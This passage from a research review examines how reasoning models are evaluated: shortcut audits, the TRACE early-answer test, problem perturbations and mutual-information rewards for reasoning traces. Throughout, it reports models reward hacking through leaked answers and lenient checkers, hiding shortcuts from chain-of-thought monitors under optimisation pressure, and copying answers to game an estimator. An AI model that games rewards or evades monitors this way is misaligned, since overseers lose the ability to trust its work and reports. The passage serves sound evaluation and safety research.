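To test this panel, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, chosen to include many suspected shortcuts. Ren and colleagues report that the panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of them. It caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions they considered clean. Chemistry was the weakest subject, with 65% agreement and only 44% of shortcuts caught. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed.

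Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. But at the error rates from the expert sample, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions, and would overcount them below that. The error rates clearly vary, however, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, far less than 17%. A separate correction, based on an earlier version of the audit, also raised the estimates in all three subjects. The panel plausibly undercounted shortcuts in the collection as a whole, but the expert sample does not establish that it did so for each model.

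#### Rates and rankings

The panel flagged 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to HLE questions. These figures include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, the flagged share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, which the team deliberately included as a weak model.

Difficulty is only part of the explanation. The rate was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas, but they do not claim to have shown that this is the cause.

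Removing the flagged answers from each model's score changes the order at the top:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) | Accuracy without flagged answers (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 | 1st to 3rd |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 | 2nd to 1st |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 | 3rd to 5th |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 | 4th to 4th |
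| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 | 5th to 2nd |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 | 6th to 6th |

The other five models keep their places. The new order at the top is tentative, because with only about 320 solutions per model, a score near 45% has a standard error of almost 3 points. The voting rule may also have contributed to Gemini's rise, since flagging one of its solutions took two votes out of two, while flagging one of Kimi-K3's took two out of three. It is more certain that several points of every model's accuracy came from answers that the panel did not accept as derived.

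The team then asked three of the models to solve problems under instructions that ruled out shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest version, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, though the instructions also reduced the number of honest solutions. On competition mathematics, a milder version raised the share of correct and unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had taken shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

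Ren and colleagues conjecture that models do this because reinforcement learning often rewards only a match with the answer key, so a model that guesses and checks will always do at least as well as one that gives up. They say that they do not claim causality, and they ran no training experiment to test the conjecture. In their comparison of successive versions of the same models, shortcut rates fell from version to version in the GPT and Gemini lines, but in the Claude Opus line they fell from 50% to 20% and then rose to 35% with the newest version.

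### TRACE: how early the model can answer

Checking a model's written reasoning cannot catch a shortcut that leaves no sign in the text. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, 2025) trained small models on mathematics problems with the correct answer placed before the question, where it looked like a problem number. One problem asked how many carrots a horse could earn by hopping around a chessboard. The model worked out a gain of 2 carrots, then concluded that the maximum was 0, which was the leaked answer. Its trace reads like a clumsy calculation with a correction at the end.

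Their method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), starts from the idea that exploiting a leak takes less work than solving the problem. A model that relies on the leak should be able to give the rewarded answer long before its written reasoning gets there. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a finished trace and cut it off at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
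2. At each point, add the markers that end the reasoning and make the model answer at once.
3. Sample several answers (five in the mathematics experiments) and average their rewards.
4. Plot the average reward against the fraction of the trace that the model was allowed to keep, and compute the area under the curve.

If r(t) is the average reward after a fraction t of the trace, the score is the integral of r(t) from 0 to 1. Suppose a model earns 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 1 when it answers after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its trace. Joining the points with straight lines gives a score of 0.175. A model that earns 0.8 at the start and 1 at the other four points scores 0.975. Wang and colleagues use the same model's average score before reinforcement learning to decide what counts as suspiciously high. Other researchers had used early answers to test faithfulness, but they checked whether the answer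 stayed the same, whereas TRACE measures the reward.

The loophole in each experiment was either a solution leaked in the prompt or a faulty reward, which accepted any negative number in mathematics and any program containing "else" in coding. For the leaks, the researchers labelled a response as a hack if the model failed after they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. For the faulty rewards, they scored the response again with a correct checker.

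TRACE detected cheating better than a larger model that read the traces, as measured by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks found and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on leaked mathematics answers, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while the 72-billion-parameter reader levelled off at about 0.7. On code with leaked solutions, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when only some of the training problems had a loophole. Neither the length of the traces nor the KL divergence from the starting model distinguished the models that cheated from those that did not.

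In these experiments, accuracy also clearly diverged from reasoning quality. Training accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the answers leaked, but the model then failed on problems without the leak. Disguising the leaked number as a short calculation only slowed this down.

#### When an early answer is innocent

A high TRACE score means that the model did not need most of its written reasoning, which can happen without cheating. A capable model can work out 3 × 12 − 4 before writing anything. Wang and colleagues add that a model may guess early on multiple-choice questions, and that training can teach it to keep writing long after it has settled on the right answer, which raises its scores on all problems. They suggest measuring this general rise on clean problems and adjusting the threshold to match, but have not tried it. The threshold also depends on the model not having exploited leaks before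 training. If it did, its scores start high and later cheating is harder to detect.

TRACE is most useful on problems that the model should find hard, because an early correct answer is unexpected there. The evidence so far comes from small models and loopholes that the researchers planted. They expect that training against the score would teach models to hold back the rewarded answer until the end of the trace, but they have not tested this.

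### Changing the problem

A simpler test for memorisation is to alter the problem and see whether the model still solves it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known version in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, and generated 50 variants of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8b. Adding one clause that looked relevant but was useless lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw contamination as one possible explanation, but also concluded that the models of the time were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

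That conclusion has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the same models, accounting for the dependence between the 50 variants of each question. Only 8 of the 20 showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only 4 of those 8 changes remained significant. Failing to multiply large numbers is a weakness, but not evidence of memorised solutions. However, with only 100 original questions, the test could easily miss a drop of a few points. Długosz and colleagues also left out the proprietary models and the useless-clause test, so their criticism does not apply to the most dramatic result.

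Newer models lose much less accuracy when these school problems are changed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98% of the originals and scored about 97% with irrelevant sentences added, though this second score gives more weight to heavily altered questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94% to 95%, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68%. But these changes kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorised the answers could still get the altered questions right.

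Golsefid's last kind of change made the question unanswerable. All four models usually flagged questions that lacked essential information. When the question rested on an impossible premise, the three models accessed through an API, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged it only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic. The instructions asked for a number, which may have encouraged this, and a language model judged the responses. Accuracy on a normal benchmark cannot measure this failure, because the benchmark contains no such questions.

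Results on competition problems are less reassuring. Luong and colleagues had experts rework olympiad problems by changing numbers, adding distractions or replacing an equation with an equivalent one, and every model they tested did worse on the new versions. *RIDE* (2025) used a model to rewrite problems from two American competitions and found that scores fell by a relative average of 21.7%. GPT-5's scores fell, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 90% and 100%. However, the RIDE rewrites were meant to be harder, so one would expect lower scores even from a model that had memorised nothing. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the distractions added to the olympiad problems.

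Comparing scores on published and newly written problems avoids the need to rewrite problems, but the two sets can differ in difficulty. In the proof-writing test by Luong and colleagues, human experts gave Grok 4 (heavy) 76.2% of the points on the 2025 USA olympiad but only 11.1% on 18 new problems, and o3 fell from 52.4% to 15.1%. Google's own Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0% and 61.1%, so the new problems were not too hard for every model. Part of the gap for the other models could still reflect difficulty, since the published set had only six problems. Part could also reflect failed queries, which left Grok with no points on three problems.

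### Accuracy on new, well-checked problems

Defenders of accuracy can reply that most of these failures come from the problems used, not from the score. A model cannot have memorised a problem written after its training ended. If the answer is also hard to guess and absent from the prompt, the model has few ways to get it other than working it out. Checking against an answer key is also unaffected by a confident tone or tidy layout, either of which can raise the score a learned grader gives. Even guessing and checking is an ability of sorts if it keeps working on new problems.

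This argument is strong when the target is the ability to solve new problems, and final-answer accuracy is harder to fake than any other proxy in common use. Testing on new problems can also quickly correct an inflated impression of a model's ability. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports that models with near-perfect scores on the AIME, an American school competition, scored below 10% on 25 research-level problems in April 2026. Much of that gap is due to the research problems being harder, but it shows that a near-perfect score on an old benchmark guarantees little about performance on new problems.

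The argument is weaker for validity. Ren and colleagues found the most shortcuts on hard questions with answers that are easy to check, and writing new questions of the same kind would not change that. Grok 4 correctly answered 73.1% of the short-answer olympiad problems that Luong and colleagues had reworked, but earned only 18.6% of the points on their advanced proof problems. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap is not an exact measure of unsupported answers, but a high score on the first set does not guarantee sound proofs.

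Good new problems also take a lot of expert work, and they do not stay new once published. In Ren and colleagues' audit, experts found that about 3% of the sampled questions had wrong reference answers or conditions that nothing could satisfy, so even established benchmarks need specialist checking. Luong and colleagues had mathematicians and International Mathematical Olympiad medallists vet every problem in their set. They then published it, and they expect its problems and solutions to end up in future models' training data.

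## Mutual information between question, reasoning and answer

Final-answer accuracy does not measure the quality of what a model writes before its answer. Mutual information is one way to score this reasoning trace. It is appealing because a program can compute it from the model's own probabilities, without anyone marking the steps. But researchers use the term for at least four different quantities. A trace can score high on one and zero on another, and only two of the four involve the correct answer.

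In the table, X is the question, Z the trace, O the model's answer and A the correct answer. Anything after a vertical bar is already known. A hidden state is the list of numbers inside the network as it processes one token.

| Quantity | What it links | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z) | The question and the trace | The trace would suit any of the questions equally well |
| I(O;Z\|X) | The trace and the model's own answer | Reading the trace does not help to predict the model's answer |
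| I(A;step\|X, earlier steps) | One step and the correct answer | The step leaves the odds of the correct answer unchanged |
| I(h;A) | A hidden state and the correct answer | The hidden state is unrelated to the correct answer |

### Question and reasoning: template collapse

A reasoning trace that responds to its question should be hard to mistake for a trace about another question. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured this in agents, which are models that act over several turns, on tasks including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, mathematics questions and shopping on a simulated website. During reinforcement learning, the agents' reasoning often drifted towards stock phrases that would have suited any input, a pattern the paper calls template collapse.

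Researchers who monitor training usually track entropy, which misses the problem. The total variety of a model's traces has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z|X) measures how much traces vary for the same question, and I(X;Z) measures how much of the overall variation comes from the question. If a model picks uniformly at random from four stock traces, whatever the question, its traces have 2 bits of entropy for each question and 2 bits overall, so I(X;Z) is 0. If another model faces four equally common questions and writes a different fixed trace for each, its traces also have 2 bits of entropy overall, but H(Z|X) is 0 and I(X;Z) is 2 bits. Choosing between the models by H(Z|X) alone would therefore favour the one with stock traces.

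Nobody can compute I(X;Z) exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by cross-scoring:

1. Take a batch of questions, with several traces for each.
2. For every trace, compute how probable that exact text would have been after each question in the batch.
3. Count how often a trace is most probable after its own question. For a continuous score, take its log-probability after its own question, subtract the log of its average probability across all the questions, and divide by its length in tokens.

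If the traces are pure templates, the continuous score falls to about 0 and the count falls to chance, which is 12.5% in a batch of eight questions. But a model can score well without reasoning well, because a trace that opens with "Anna buys 3 boxes and breaks 4 eggs" is easy to match to its question even if every later line is wrong. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is valid, though a low score is still a useful warning.

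#### What a correlation of 0.39 supports

Wang and colleagues varied three training settings and compared each run's task success with its mutual information and entropy scores. One mutual information score had a Spearman correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures' correlations were between −0.11 and −0.14. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly. The researchers conclude that mutual information predicts performance twice as reliably as entropy, and that entropy's correlation with performance has the wrong sign.

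These figures support a weaker claim. If score and success followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.39, the higher-scoring of two runs would also be the more successful one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That could help someone decide which runs to inspect, but it is a poor basis for choosing between two of them. With 30 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.39 correlation would stretch from about 0.03 to 0.66, and even with 100 runs a correlation of −0.14 would be compatible with zero. The score is also one of several variants, and if the team chose it for its result, part of the 0.39 is luck.

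The correlation may also have a common cause. One of the three settings was the strength of a filter the team designed to prevent template collapse. They trace the collapse to questions on which all of a model's attempts earn nearly the same reward. On these questions the advantages shrink towards zero, but the KL penalty and any entropy bonus still affect the update, and they act on every trace in the same way regardless of the question. The filter therefore keeps only the questions whose rewards vary most in each round. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. It raised the average across tasks for every algorithm and model the team tried, although a few individual results fell by up to 3 points.

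Since the filter raised both task success and the mutual information score, the two would correlate across runs even if neither affected the other. The best evidence that the score is useful for monitoring is that it fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Wang and colleagues used the score only to observe training. If they had rewarded it, the model could easily have raised it by restating the question.

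### Information about the correct answer

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs Through Information Theory* (Ton, Taufiq and Liu, 2024) proposes scoring each reasoning step by its information gain, which is how much it adds to what the question and earlier steps already reveal about the correct answer. In practice, a model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the step. If the step raises that probability from 25% to 50%, the gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

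The result depends on which model makes the estimate. The question already determines the correct answer, so a perfect solver would be certain of it from the start and would gain no information from any step. Steps are informative only to a predictor that cannot yet work out the answer without them. If a predictor can solve the egg problem without intermediate steps, the false line "3 × 12 = 38" may not lower the estimate, because the probability of 32 stays high throughout.

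The same calculation could serve as a reward, with each step rewarded by its own gain. The gains along a trace add up to the log-probability of the correct answer at the end minus its log-probability at the start, because the intermediate terms cancel. A trace that starts with a guess of "32" and then fills a page therefore receives the same total reward as one that derives the answer. Rewarding steps separately changes which steps get credit but not the total. The reward also requires an answer key, so it can't replace accuracy where no key exists.

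#### Peaks at "Wait" and "So"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for information about the correct answer in models' hidden states. They gave six open reasoning models questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each token a model wrote, they measured how closely the token's hidden state was related to the hidden state the same model produces when it reads the reference answer.

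The estimator is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly pairs of cases that are similar on one variable tend to be similar on the other. HSIC is zero for independent variables, but it isn't mutual information and has no unit such as bits or nats. Its size depends on the similarity measure. The average was 0.06 for one 70-billion-parameter model and 4.0 for a 32-billion-parameter one, but this doesn't mean that the smaller model's hidden states held 67 times as much information. It is safer to compare tokens of the same model than to compare models.

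Mutual information was low and steady at most tokens, with occasional sharp peaks. Qian and colleagues counted a token as a peak if its value was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, and between 0.5% and 5% of tokens qualified. When they converted the hidden state at each peak into its most probable word, they mostly got words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". The peaks were milder in the models that these reasoning models were built from.

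To test whether these words matter, the researchers set their probability to zero while the model was writing. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell substantially, whereas banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. This is good evidence that accuracy depends on these words, but weaker evidence that it does so because they fall on peaks. A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, most of which rarely occur in mathematics, so a random ban may remove almost nothing the model would have written. A fairer comparison would ban equally common connecting words that don't fall on peaks.

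Qian and colleagues also prove that the bounds on a model's error rate fall as its hidden states hold more combined information about the correct answer. Each hidden state adds to that total only the information that earlier ones lacked. A peak reflects the information in one hidden state alone, which may repeat what earlier states held, so the theorem doesn't show that peaks reduce errors.

When a model finished early, the team appended one of these words and let it continue. On GSM8K and MATH500, this gave higher accuracy than the unmodified model at the same token budget. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it did slightly worse at some budgets and overtook the unmodified model only above about 6,000 tokens. The gain may come from prompting the model to carry on. But a model trained to write "Wait" more often could learn to write the word without rechecking anything.

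### Reasoning and the model's own answer

I(O;Z|X) needs no answer key, which makes it attractive as a reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, estimate it from the 16 traces that their version of GRPO samples for each question. For an answer oᵢ that followed trace zᵢ, the score is

ln π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) − ln [(1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|zₖ,x)]

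where π is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The first term measures how probable the answer is after its own trace. The second does the same for the average trace in the group, including its own.

The correct answer to the egg problem is 32. If all 16 traces lead to 32 with certainty, every probability in the formula is 1. Every score is then ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, whether the traces are exemplary derivations or nonsense.

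Now suppose that 8 traces lead to 32 and the other 8 add the broken eggs and lead to 40. Each answer has a probability of 1 after its own trace and 0.5 on average across all 16 traces, so every score is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The scores would be the same if each trace consisted only of "The answer is 32" or "The answer is 40". If the model improves from being right half the time to being right every time, its score falls from 0.69 to 0.

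The problem is worse when the answers split unevenly. If 15 traces lead to the correct answer, 32, and one leads to 40, each correct answer scores ln(16/15), or 0.06 nats, and the wrong answer scores ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Under GRPO, this term alone would therefore favour the wrong answer, so the reward for correctness has to outweigh it.

The examples follow from a general limit. I(O;Z|X) equals H(O|X) − H(O|Z,X), so it cannot exceed H(O|X), the entropy of the model's answers to that question. If a model always gives the same answer, that entropy is zero. Rewards for low entropy or high confidence lower this limit, so they may work against a mutual information reward. The limit matters less for long outputs. There are many ways to write a correct program, so even if a model always succeeds, its trace can still help predict which program it will write.

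The estimator also limits the score to at most ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Each answer's own trace is one of the 16 in the average, so the average probability is at least a sixteenth of the probability after that trace. A trace that determined every line of a long program might carry far more information than this limit allows the estimate to show. Anwar and colleagues also divide the score by the length of the output, so that the model has no incentive to write longer outputs.

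### Necessary but not sufficient

Anwar and colleagues want traces that help a monitor, a second model that reads traces to detect some attribute Y of the output, such as whether a program works only on the tests its author could see. An ideal monitor that reads the question X and the trace Z can be more accurate than an ideal monitor that reads only the question, by at most √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)). Here I(Y;Z|X) is the information, in nats, that the trace adds about Y beyond what the question provides. A trace that adds 0.02 nats can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, and one that adds none cannot raise it.

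Because the attribute depends only on the output and the question, the information in the trace splits as follows:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

A positive I(O;Z|X) is necessary because if it is zero, so is I(Y;Z|X), and the trace cannot help an ideal monitor with any attribute of the output. It is not sufficient, because all the information may lie in the last term. For example, a trace might reveal the names of a program's variables but not whether the program works in general. Anwar and colleagues also point out that a trace can meet the condition by justifying an output after the fact, or just by containing pieces of it.

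Nonzero mutual information is a necessary condition for monitoring only when the monitor already knows the model's habits. Suppose a model cheats on every problem and admits it every time. An ideal monitor would know this without reading the traces, so the mutual information is zero, but an auditor new to the model would learn a great deal from them. Anwar and colleagues came close to this case when they trained a model on programming problems using only a flawed reward, and 96% of its programs ended up exploiting the flaw. The estimated mutual information was 0.002 nats, the lowest of the five reward schemes compared, yet the monitor judged 92% of the model's traces correctly.

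### Training on the score

For their main experiments, Anwar and colleagues built three tasks whose rewards had deliberate loopholes:

- In programming, the model saw two tests and earned the reward by passing them. A hidden third test helped to show whether the program worked in general.
- In hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In formalisation, the model translated theorems into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It earned the reward if the translation compiled, whether or not it said the same as the original.

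The 7-billion-parameter model also earned a reward when the monitor found no sign of cheating in its trace. Under this optimisation pressure, the monitor's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then multiplied the mutual information score by a constant, capped it, and added it to the reward. For programming tasks, the cap was half the reward for passing the tests.

The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over three runs (two for formalisation). "True reward" refers to training the model on a check without the loophole. Estimates are in nats, divided by output length.

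| Task and reward | Estimate | Monitor accuracy (%) | Outputs exploiting the loophole (%) | Correct outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: task + monitor | 0.004 | 28.5 | 72.0 | 25.4 |
| Programming: task + monitor + mutual information | 0.030 | 88.9 | 11.9 | 71.2 |
| Programming: true reward | 0.015 | 92.1 | 7.0 | 78.3 |
| Mathematics: task + monitor | −0.160 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 1.4 |
| Mathematics: task + monitor + mutual information | 0.069 | 94.3 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
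| Mathematics: true reward | −0.011 | 90.2 | 2.6 | 23.6 |
| Formalisation: task + monitor | 0.023 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 0.6 |
| Formalisation: task + monitor + mutual information | 0.059 | 51.2 | 25.8 | 23.3 |
| Formalisation: true reward | 0.019 | 78.7 | 7.2 | 34.1 |

Exploitation fell sharply in all three tasks, and correct outputs increased. Exploitation also fell sharply, from 97.6% to 18.4%, when the formalisation task was repeated with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. In these experiments, optimising a proxy clearly improved the target. Anwar and colleagues suggest that in the programming task an honest solution satisfies all the rewards. The mutual information reward favours outputs that follow from the trace, and the monitor reward penalises traces that reveal a shortcut, so a model can earn both by solving the problem and explaining how.

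True mutual information is never negative, so the negative averages in mathematics are not literally estimates of it. Dividing by output length can make the averages negative. These averages are still meaningful, because a single score is negative when an answer is less probable after its own trace than after the average trace in the group. The reward therefore penalises such answers for not fitting their reasoning.

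#### What the monitor's accuracy shows

The monitor's accuracy in programming rose because the model cheated less, and there is little evidence that the monitor became better at telling the remaining cheats from honest programs. Without the mutual information reward, 72.0% of outputs exploited the loophole, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 28.0% of the time, and the actual monitor was right 28.5% of the time. With the reward, never flagging anything would have scored 88.1%, and the monitor scored 88.9%. In formalisation, the monitor scored 51.2%, well below the 74.2% it would have scored by never flagging anything.

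Grades from GPT-5.4-mini are more direct evidence that the traces improved. The model scored how completely each trace explained the answer, from 0 to 4. Adding the mutual information reward raised the average score from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 in formalisation, but barely changed it in mathematics, where it was already 3.3. However, these scores are a learned grader's judgement, and they may have risen partly because a model that solves problems honestly has more to explain.

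#### Signs of over-optimisation

In all three tasks, the model trained on the true reward mostly didn't cheat and produced slightly more correct outputs than the model trained with the mutual information reward, but it had a lower mutual information estimate. The model trained with the mutual information reward had both a higher estimate and better results than the model that mostly cheated. A developer who chose among all these models by highest estimate would not have picked the most accurate one in any of the tasks.

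Optimising the mutual information estimate more strongly did more damage. When Anwar and colleagues raised the reward cap too far for a 3-billion-parameter model, correct programs became rarer and monitor accuracy fell, because the model collapsed to very simple traces and often wrote degenerate outputs that failed even the visible tests. In another experiment, with simple equations and conflicting rewards, the run with by far the highest estimate was much less accurate. The estimate uses the model's own probabilities, so it measures how informative a trace is to that model, and another reader may learn much less from the same trace.

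The right settings varied widely. The estimate was almost two orders of magnitude lower for one model than for the others on the programming task, so the researchers had to use a much larger multiplier. They could see which settings worked because they had built the loopholes and knew which outputs exploited them. A developer who doesn't know the loophole would have to set the cap without that information.

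### Copying the answer into the trace

The obvious way to make an answer predictable from a trace is to write the answer in the trace. Anwar and colleagues first checked for this copying in their main experiments by comparing models trained on the mutual information reward with models trained on the true reward. Copying did not increase in programming or mathematics, but in formalisation the share of traces containing the complete final output rose from 0% to 53%.

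They read these copies as drafts. Half of the copied passages began in the first 58% of the trace, and the model corrected itself in 4.8% of traces, compared with 0.5% under the true reward. Monitor accuracy stayed at about 51% when they deleted the copied text, so the copies were not what helped the monitor. Drafting is a sensible way to produce a statement that has to compile. But deleting the copies tests only their effect on the monitor. It does not measure how much they raised the estimate that the model was trained to increase.

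Small models may fail to find ways to exploit such a reward. The researchers therefore stress-tested GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, by training it for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used a standard prompt and two prompts that described the grading. One of these explained that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, and the other explained the estimator and how to exploit it.

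| Reward and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Estimate | Traces with two or more copies of the answer (%) | Explicit gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, standard | 81.6 | 0.0509 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Mutual information, told that predictability earns reward | 91.3 | 0.0642 | 55.1 | 0.9 |
| Mutual information, told how the estimator works | 90.0 | 0.0578 | 26.0 | 1.1 |
| Task only, standard | 91.4 | 0.0389 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
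| Task only, told how the estimator works | 89.8 | 0.0414 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Anwar and colleagues conclude that a model could game the reward in principle but that current models do not seem to. They point to the low rate of explicit gaming and say that the estimate did not differ meaningfully between prompts. They also argue that copying should not help, because the score compares each trace with the others in its group, and repeating an answer gives no advantage if the other traces make the same answer just as predictable.

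That argument holds when the samples agree, as with the 16 traces that all lead to 32, but fails when they disagree. Suppose half the traces make one answer 80% likely and the other half make a second answer 80% likely. The average score is 0.19 nats. If each trace also stated the answer it favoured, making that answer certain, the average would rise to 0.69 nats even though the reasoning had not improved.

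The table also allows a less reassuring interpretation. Telling the model that predictability earns reward raised the estimate by 0.0133, while switching from the task reward to the mutual information reward under the standard prompt raised it by only 0.0120. It is hard to dismiss the first difference as too small to matter if the second is taken as evidence that the reward had an effect.

The rate of explicit gaming also does not settle whether reward hacking occurred. A second model assigned that label when the trained model appeared to be exploiting the grading intentionally, but reward hacking as defined here does not require intent. Training can reinforce copying even in a model that never mentions the grader.

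Still, the table does not prove that copying caused the higher estimate. Accuracy also rose by almost 10 points under the prompt with the most copying, so the prompt changed more than the number of copies. That prompt came close to asking for an answer that readers can predict, and the researchers did not run it with the task reward alone, so some of the 55.1% may come from the model simply following the prompt. The comparison is cleaner for the prompt that explained the estimator. With that prompt, 26.0% of traces had repeated copies under the mutual information reward and 2.0% under the task reward, so the reward clearly encouraged copying. The harm to readers seems small so far. The average grade for how fully a trace explained its answer did not change under the prompt that explained the estimator, and fell from 3.81 to 3.52 out of 4 under the one with the most copying.

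### When the score stopped tracking the monitor

Before Anwar and colleagues added the estimate to the reward, it rose and fell with monitor accuracy during training in programming and mathematics. In programming, the average Pearson correlation between the two within a moving window of about 500 steps fell from 0.84 to 0.19 once the estimate was part of the reward. In mathematics it fell from 0.48 to −0.12, and in formalisation it was close to zero throughout.

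This is what Goodhart's law predicts when a correlation is put under optimisation pressure. The researchers interpret it more favourably, as a sign that the reward kept traces informative and so removed the link between being monitored and hiding the shortcut. There is also a purely statistical explanation. Without the reward, the estimate and monitor accuracy both fell a long way, which gives a strong correlation. With the reward, monitor accuracy stayed high, and when a quantity hardly varies, most of its remaining variation is noise. If the relation between the two were linear and the noise constant, reducing the spread of the estimate to an eighth would lower a correlation of 0.84 to 0.19 even if the relation did not change. Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case looks the same, with a correlation near zero among uniformly good outputs.

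The original correlation of 0.84 is also less impressive than it looks, because monitor accuracy in the programming runs was almost exactly the share of outputs that did not exploit the loophole. The estimate may therefore have reflected how often the model cheated. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to compare models with similar rates of cheating but different estimates, and test whether the monitor catches more of the cheating where the estimate is higher.

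## Confidence, entropy and length as rewards

A mutual information reward measures how much a trace reveals about the model's answer. Simpler rewards measure only how certain the model is of what it writes, or how often its answers agree. These rewards are computed from the model's own outputs, so training needs no answer key, but they also use no independent evidence. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) include them among the rewards that could replace human marking, but warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on such evidence.

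### Why confidence can track correctness

Suppose a model answers the egg problem 16 times and gets 32 in 12 of them. Arithmetic slips tend to produce different wrong answers, such as 31, 34 or 40, so the agreement is some evidence that 32 is right. Agreement is weaker evidence when errors have a common cause: if the model usually adds the broken eggs, most of its samples will agree on 40. Token probabilities can also track correctness, if the model tends to assign its next token a lower probability when it is about to make a mistake.

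Rewarding confidence makes the outputs that a model already favours more common, an effect that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call sharpening. Take a reward of 1 for matching the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise, with a KL penalty of strength β. If p is the share of samples that give the most common answer, the best possible policy for one round of training raises it to

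p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and a starting share of 60%, the common answer's share rises to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three, though real updates go only part of the way each time. If the question has only two plausible answers, accuracy rises from 60% to 97% when the common one is right and falls from 40% to 3% when it is wrong, even though the reward is the same in both cases.

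He et al. prove that if a model's most common answer to a question never changes and every update raises that answer's share, the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start. Its accuracy would then equal the starting model's majority-vote accuracy. If the favoured answer is right on 70 of 100 such questions, accuracy rises from 54% to 70% and stays there. The theorem explains an early gain and its ceiling, but not a fall below the starting accuracy, which requires the favoured answers to change. That can happen because training on one question also alters the model's answers to others.

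To observe sharpening on individual problems, the team trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using its confidence as the reward. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong.

### What each formula rewards

He et al. compared five rewards. In the table, p is the probability the model gave a token it wrote, and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over all possible tokens at that position.

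| Reward | Formula | A way to raise it without reasoning better |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Product of p over all tokens | Write fewer tokens |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average of ln p | Add predictable tokens |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average of H | Add predictable tokens |
| Self-certainty | Average KL divergence of the model's distribution from a uniform one | Make unlikely tokens even less likely |
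| Majority voting | 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Give the same answer every time |

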